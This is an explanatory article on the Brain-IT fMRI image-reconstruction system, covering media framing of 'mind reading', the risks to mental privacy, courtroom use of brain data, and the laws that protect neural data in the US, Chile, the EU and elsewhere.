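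Readers can't judge from a row of good matches how often such matches occur. Rachel Courtland, who shared the MIT Technology Review article on the day it came out, was very impressed by the reconstructions but added that the selection did "not include the failures". Beliy and colleagues do show failures in their paper. In their 1,000-way test, only about 39% of participant 1's reconstructions matched the right photograph better than any other, so it is wrong to call the reconstructions "extremely accurate copies".

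Blizovsky gave readers a better idea of the evidence in only a few sentences. He reported that Brain-IT led on seven of eight measures, averaged over four participants, and warned that a convincing picture can still contain errors. He also pointed out that the study was not a clinical test in a broad population. Readers need these details to judge the examples.

### What counts as mind reading?

Journalists who get every fact right still have to decide whether to use the phrase "mind reading". Scientists and science writers have disagreed about it since long before Brain-IT.

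*The Mechanics of Mind Reading*, an older Scientific American article, uses the term broadly to cover a range of methods for working out mental content from brain scans, including information that people aren't conscious of. Brain-IT easily qualifies by that standard, because what you see is part of your mental life, other people normally can't observe it by examining your brain, and a computer can now recover a good deal of it. The institute's announcement and Irani's lecture titles fit this usage.

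Others think the phrase promises too much. Scientific American's *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan* quotes Shailee Jain, a computational neuroscientist then at the University of Texas at Austin, on an image-reconstruction system from December 2022. "I don't think we're mind reading," she said. She thought the technology was far from being useful for patients or for doing harm. בליזובסקי raises the same question about Brain-IT in his article, and answers that the study reconstructed pictures people had viewed under experimental conditions, which isn't a general ability to decode thoughts.

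Jain objected partly to how well the technology worked. That objection is weaker now that reconstructions are much closer to the photographs than they were in 2022 and a new person needs far less scanning. Jain's objection about scope still holds, because even perfect reconstructions from Brain-IT would show only what was on the screen.

A small camera on someone's glasses, combined with an eye tracker, could record what the person was looking at more accurately than any fMRI decoder. Nobody would call that mind reading, because it reveals only what was in front of the person's eyes. In the published tests, Brain-IT recovers the same kind of information from brain scans, which is harder. The researchers score its reconstructions against the photographs, not against the person's experience, and the visual cortex can respond to things that a person doesn't consciously see. So even the milder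 claim that Brain-IT reads perceptions goes a little beyond the evidence.

The comparison also shows that the phrase would be justified if a decoder recovered something a camera could not record. When volunteers in Kyoto looked at two superimposed pictures, the reconstruction came to resemble whichever one they were concentrating on. A camera would have recorded the same image in either case, so the decoder picked up something that only the volunteer controlled. Horikawa's descriptions of videos that people were recalling go further, since there was nothing on the screen to record. A speech decoder published in 2023 and described in Scientific American also has a stronger claim to the label than Brain-IT does. It produced only an approximate version of what people heard or imagined, but nobody else could have heard the imagined speech.

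Brain-IT might pass a test like the one in Kyoto, but until someone tries it, "mind reading" is a misleading description of this system, though a defensible nickname for the research field. Most readers will take the phrase to mean access to thoughts, intentions or memories, and the headlines about "thoughts" suggest some editors did too. Quotation marks don't solve the problem, because readers can tell that something is wrong with the phrase but not what. iXBT.com's headline, translated from Russian, was "Scientists have improved the reconstruction of images a person has seen from brain activity". It is clumsy but accurate, and the word "improved" makes clear that earlier systems could already do this.

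## What protects people's brain data?

The best protection at present is that Brain-IT works only on someone who lies still in an MRI scanner, watches a screen and has already supplied scans for the system to learn from. Legal protection is patchier, because legislators wrote most of the new rules on "neural data" with consumer headsets in mind and exempted much of what hospitals and universities do.

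After the publicity for Brain-IT, the neuroscientist Tommy Sprague worried about someone extracting people's thoughts in secret. 财联社 reported that other, unnamed people fear the use of force. Both fears go beyond what Brain-IT can do. Jerry Tang, who led a 2023 study that decoded language from fMRI, said in Scientific American that his decoder can't yet "do really nefarious things", but he wants policies in place before a decoder can.

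### What an abuser would need

fMRI can't be used to decode someone's brain activity secretly, because the scanner fills a room, costs millions of dollars and works only on the person inside it. These limits would do much less to stop a government that is willing to use force and already has scanners in its hospitals. The Princeton study showed that an image decoder can work with an ordinary 3-tesla scanner, the kind many hospitals have.

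The person in the scanner also has to cooperate, and can easily choose not to. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* (2017) points out that simple muscle movements can add enough noise to make a whole recording unusable. Researchers can usually spot this, because that person's data will be much noisier than everyone else's. It is harder to catch someone who lies still but ignores the task or lets their mind wander.

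Tang's team tested this kind of resistance. Three participants had each spent 16 hours in the scanner listening to stories, so the decoder was well trained on their brain activity. When the team asked them to tell a different story in their heads, the decoder produced gibberish. Alexander Huth, the study's senior author, said it "just kind of fell apart entirely".

Nobody has published a similar test of Brain-IT. Silently telling a story would probably disrupt it less, because the early visual areas keep responding to whatever is in front of the eyes. Closing your eyes would certainly disrupt it, and concentrating on one part of a picture might distort the result, as it did in the Kyoto experiment with superimposed pictures.

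An interrogator would gain little from forcing a prisoner to look at pictures, because even a perfect reconstruction would only show what the interrogator chose to display. To learn a secret, the interrogator would need to decode what the prisoner remembers or imagines, and the prisoner could think about something else.

*Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) argues that it is a mistake to dismiss privacy concerns just because decoding requires a person's cooperation. Some people have deep-brain stimulators that record brain activity and adjust treatment in response. They have a medical reason to cooperate, but they need protection from other uses of the recordings.

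Speech implants pose the same problem, and how serious it is depends on which signals they use. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (2026) compares decoders that read commands to the speech muscles with decoders that read meaning. The muscle commands are weak unless someone is deliberately trying to speak, which gives the user some control. Meaning is present whether or not the person wants to communicate, so decoders that read it are better suited to surveillance. Tang's decoder and the semantic half of Brain-IT both work on meaning.

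Even the first kind of decoder can pick up private speech. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), two people with implants did a counting task without being told to say the numbers silently. The decoder produced number words significantly more often during this task than when they silently spoke set sentences.

### Which protections are weakening?

The need to train a decoder on each person's scans is the protection weakening fastest. In 2023, Tang's decoder needed 16 hours of scans from each person. Brain-IT adapts to a new person with one hour of scans, and PictorialCortex makes rougher pictures without any training on that person's scans.

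Researchers are trying to do the same for language. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) tested whether a decoder trained on some people could transfer to another person. The transfer works by aligning people's brain responses to the same material, which can be a silent film. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (2026) applies this to encoders, training a model on one person's responses to five hours of stories and then using silent films to adapt it to another person. The goal is medical, as the method could help map language in children and in people who have trouble understanding speech. But it also suggests that someone could adapt a language decoder to a person who had only watched films.

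In 2023, scientists disagreed about how much customisation future brain decoders would need. Martin Schrimpf, a computational neuroscientist in Lausanne, guessed that they would need less as researchers found out what brains have in common. Huth expected more accurate models to need even more. Brain-IT's results fit both views, since one hour of scanning is enough for a good picture but more scans still improve it.

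An abuser could also get one hour of scans under a pretext much more easily than 40, for example by inviting someone to join a seemingly harmless study of how people look at photographs. The abuser may not need to repeat that hour for every session, since the Princeton decoder still worked on a second visit.

Most existing hospital scans couldn't be used to adapt Brain-IT to a person, because an ordinary head MRI shows anatomy and doesn't record brain activity. Adapting it would require functional scans of that person and a record of which picture they were looking at each time.

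Even with better adaptation, decoding still requires a scanner and a cooperative person. A portable device such as EEG would remove the need for a scanner, but pictures decoded from EEG are still much worse than those decoded from fMRI.

### What stored scans could reveal later

In *Brain-based mind reading for lawyers*, Claydon (2017) asks how anyone can give informed consent to storing a brain scan from a forensic examination when later science may find things in it that nobody could foresee. Such records might stay in databases for years, move between countries and agencies, and eventually reach employers or insurers.

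Participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset consented before anyone could turn such brain scans into good pictures or use them to answer questions. Decoding their scans is harmless because the experimenters chose the photographs they saw. The same methods could be more intrusive if the stored scans came from people recalling events in their own lives.

Later models can't recover details that the scanner never recorded, but they may reveal sensitive information even without much detail. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (2026) distinguishes between decoding what someone is thinking and finding statistical links between brain data and personal characteristics, such as fatigue, personality traits and the risk of psychiatric or neurological illness. Finding these links can threaten privacy without decoding any thoughts.

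For stored scans, the more serious risk seems to be that someone could use them to infer a person's health rather than to reconstruct what they saw. An insurer has no use for a picture someone saw in the scanner but might pay for an estimate of their risk of dementia. Such estimates may also work on scans of people at rest, so the old recordings wouldn't need to include a list of pictures. The person also has no chance to resist, because the scan has already been recorded.

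### Could a court use it?

Some coverage of Brain-IT, including 财联社's report, cited a 2017 paper on "brain-based mind reading" in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*. According to 财联社, the paper discussed lie detection on defendants, prisoners and potential jurors, and warned about unethical, coercive uses. The journal published at least two pieces on the subject that year, an article by Gerben Meynen and a reply by Claydon.

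Meynen's 2017 article *Brain-based mind reading in forensic psychiatry* sorts techniques partly by whether they require the person to cooperate passively, cooperate actively or simply be awake. Brain-IT requires all three to some extent, so it is poorly suited to coercive use.

A recognition test would be more useful to the police than a reconstruction. In a concealed information test, an examiner shows a suspect objects connected with a crime and looks for a brain response that suggests familiarity. Claydon notes that suspects can't suppress this response as long as they cooperate with the test. They also may not know what the examiner is looking for, whereas in a traditional lie-detector test they hear the questions.

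But a response doesn't prove guilt. Claydon warns against reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a brain area that a particular mental process took place. A suspect might recognise a knife because they own a similar one. Murphy and Rissman (2020) add in *Evidence of memory from brain data* that any memory may be flawed, so even a reliable detector could confirm only that a witness remembers something, not that the memory is accurate. If a decoder like Brain-IT ever reconstructed a face from a witness's memory, the picture would be even worse evidence, because the image generator could have supplied most of the features.

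American courts have so far kept out fMRI lie detection. In a Maryland murder trial, Judge Eric Johnson refused to admit it because scientists did not generally accept the method, although the evidence might have helped the defendant. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016) describes the case and adds that scientific opinion hadn't changed since. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (2024) found that courts rejected such evidence in all three American cases it examined. India's criminal justice system, however, has used EEG-based lie detection.

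Rules of evidence don't stop officials from using a test outside the courtroom. American courts very rarely accept polygraph results, but some government agencies regularly use the test to screen employees, according to *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017). Britain has trained probation officers to use lie detection on released sex offenders. The same could happen with brain scans if they became cheap enough.

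Screening produces many false accusations even when a test sounds accurate. A 2005 study linked to Cephos, a company that sold fMRI lie detection, claimed about 90% reliability. If that figure applies equally to liars and honest people, an agency that tests 1,000 employees, ten of whom are lying, would catch nine liars but also flag 99 of the 990 honest employees. More than nine in ten of the people flagged would be innocent.

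Shen (2013), in *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law*, doubts that panic about mental privacy is justified. He thinks the bigger danger is that governments and companies will misuse or misinterpret brain data, rather than collect it secretly. He also expects the US Constitution's limits on searches and forced self-incrimination to give people at least some protection from compelled mind reading.

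France has a more specific rule. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (2013) describes a 2011 law that restricted brain imaging to medicine, research and expert evidence in court, and required written consent that the person can withdraw at any time. In 2021 France amended the law to exclude functional imaging from expert evidence, so a French court can't order a Brain-IT reconstruction.

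### What the laws cover

Few of the newer rules put direct limits on the kind of scanning that Brain-IT uses.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover research or clinical fMRI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado privacy law | Neural data added in 2024 | Mostly exempt |
| California privacy law | Neural data added from January 2025 | Mostly exempt |
| Montana genetic privacy law | Neural data added from October 2025 | Mostly exempt |
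| Connecticut privacy law | Neural data added from July 2026 | Mostly exempt |
| US MIND Act | Proposed | Within its definitions, but the bill mainly orders a study |
| Chile's constitution | Amended in 2021 | Yes, in principle |
| EU data protection regulation | In application since 2018 | Yes, with special rules for research |
| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted in November 2025 | Yes, but it isn't binding |

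The four American states added neural data to existing privacy laws. All four laws define it broadly enough to include fMRI recordings, but they mainly regulate companies that deal with consumers. They generally exempt medical records covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, as well as data from regulated research on human subjects. The laws could therefore cover a company that sold brain scans directly to the public, but usually not a university hospital running the same scanner.

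The state laws also differ in ways that matter for a system like Brain-IT. Colorado protects neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. On a plain reading, that excludes data used only to reconstruct what a person saw. California excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data, so it is unclear whether the law covers Brain-IT's predicted scans. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system, which includes the brain.

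The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data* states that these laws require clear consent. This overstates California's protection, which lets people tell a business to limit its use of their neural data but doesn't generally require the business to ask first.

No U.S. federal law specifically covers neural data, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025) explains. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), would give the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, a year to study the subject and recommend rules. It defines neurotechnology as any "device, system, or procedure" that measures or alters the nervous system for certain purposes, which includes hospital and research scanners.

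The MIND Act would require a study of neural data but place no new limits on companies, hospitals or universities. Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* calls the bill a significant step beyond the state laws, and it is wider in scope. The study would examine the sale of neural data in bankruptcies, its use by police and employers, and whether some uses should be illegal even with consent. It would also consider separate consent for using people's data to build "computational models of the brain", a phrase that describes Brain-IT's encoder well.

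The bill would place binding restrictions only on federal agencies. After the one-year study, officials would have 180 days to draft guidance and another 60 to make it binding. The ban on violating it would start a year later, about two years and eight months after the bill became law. According to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, the bill was in committee, where it had been since its introduction in September 2025. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

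Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment doesn't mention any device, so it should apply to fMRI as well as headsets. It leaves the detailed conditions to ordinary legislation.

The amendment's main test so far involved a consumer EEG headset. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, bought the headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored his recordings on its servers. He sued, and in August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymised the data it used for research, but the court held that research use required his specific consent. That reasoning could also restrict the reuse of old fMRI scans, though the court didn't have to decide that question.

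European data protection law doesn't mention neural data, but it covers any information about an identifiable person, including a named patient's fMRI scan or a headset recording. Health data get stronger protection, and using them usually requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground. It is less clear whether a healthy volunteer's brain response to a photograph counts as health data. The law also treats later scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, provided there are safeguards. This makes it easier to reuse stored scans in ways participants didn't expect.

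UNESCO's recommendation covers medical and research uses as well as consumer devices. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor staff. Governments can ignore it without legal penalty, though it may influence the laws they write.

The American state laws largely do not cover de-identified data. The Natural Scenes Dataset labels its participants with numbers instead of names, so these laws would probably put few limits on a company that trained a decoder on it. The dataset's licence for research and education would restrict such a company more directly.

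### Do people need new "neurorights"?

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno's influential paper *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* proposed new rights to mental privacy, mental integrity, psychological continuity and cognitive liberty, which includes the freedom to refuse neurotechnology. Ordinary privacy law mostly protects information after a person has expressed or recorded it. Brain data might reveal something a person never chose to express, and people can't filter their brain activity as they can their words.

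Existing freedoms may not fill that gap. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* (2017) observes that American courts understand freedom of thought as freedom from interference or punishment. A brain scan used to establish what someone did doesn't clearly violate that freedom, because the state would only be reading the person's thoughts, and the punishment would be for the act.

Opponents reply that judges can apply existing rights. The European Court of Human Rights, for instance, could develop a right to mental privacy from its case law. On this view, governments should spell out what current rights mean for particular technologies, since a new right would need the same work before anyone could rely on it.

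Both sides can cite the Emotiv case, because the Chilean court relied on the amendment protecting brain activity as well as the constitution's older right to privacy. Girardi might well have won without the amendment, though a court might have been less willing to treat data from a headset as a constitutional matter.

Another objection is that rights shouldn't be tied to the brain, because eye movements, heart rate and tone of voice can also reveal someone's mental state. Companies can collect these signals far more cheaply than fMRI scans. If the aim is to stop an employer from inferring that a worker is depressed, it shouldn't matter whether the evidence came from a scanner or a webcam. The MIND Act's sponsors seem to have accepted this point, because their study would cover such signals too.

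That objection is persuasive for most commercial uses today. It is weaker for compelled decoding of memories or silent speech, because a webcam could not obtain the same information. A country can act against such uses without first settling the debate about neurorights. For example, a short provision in France's civil code keeps functional brain scans out of its courtrooms.
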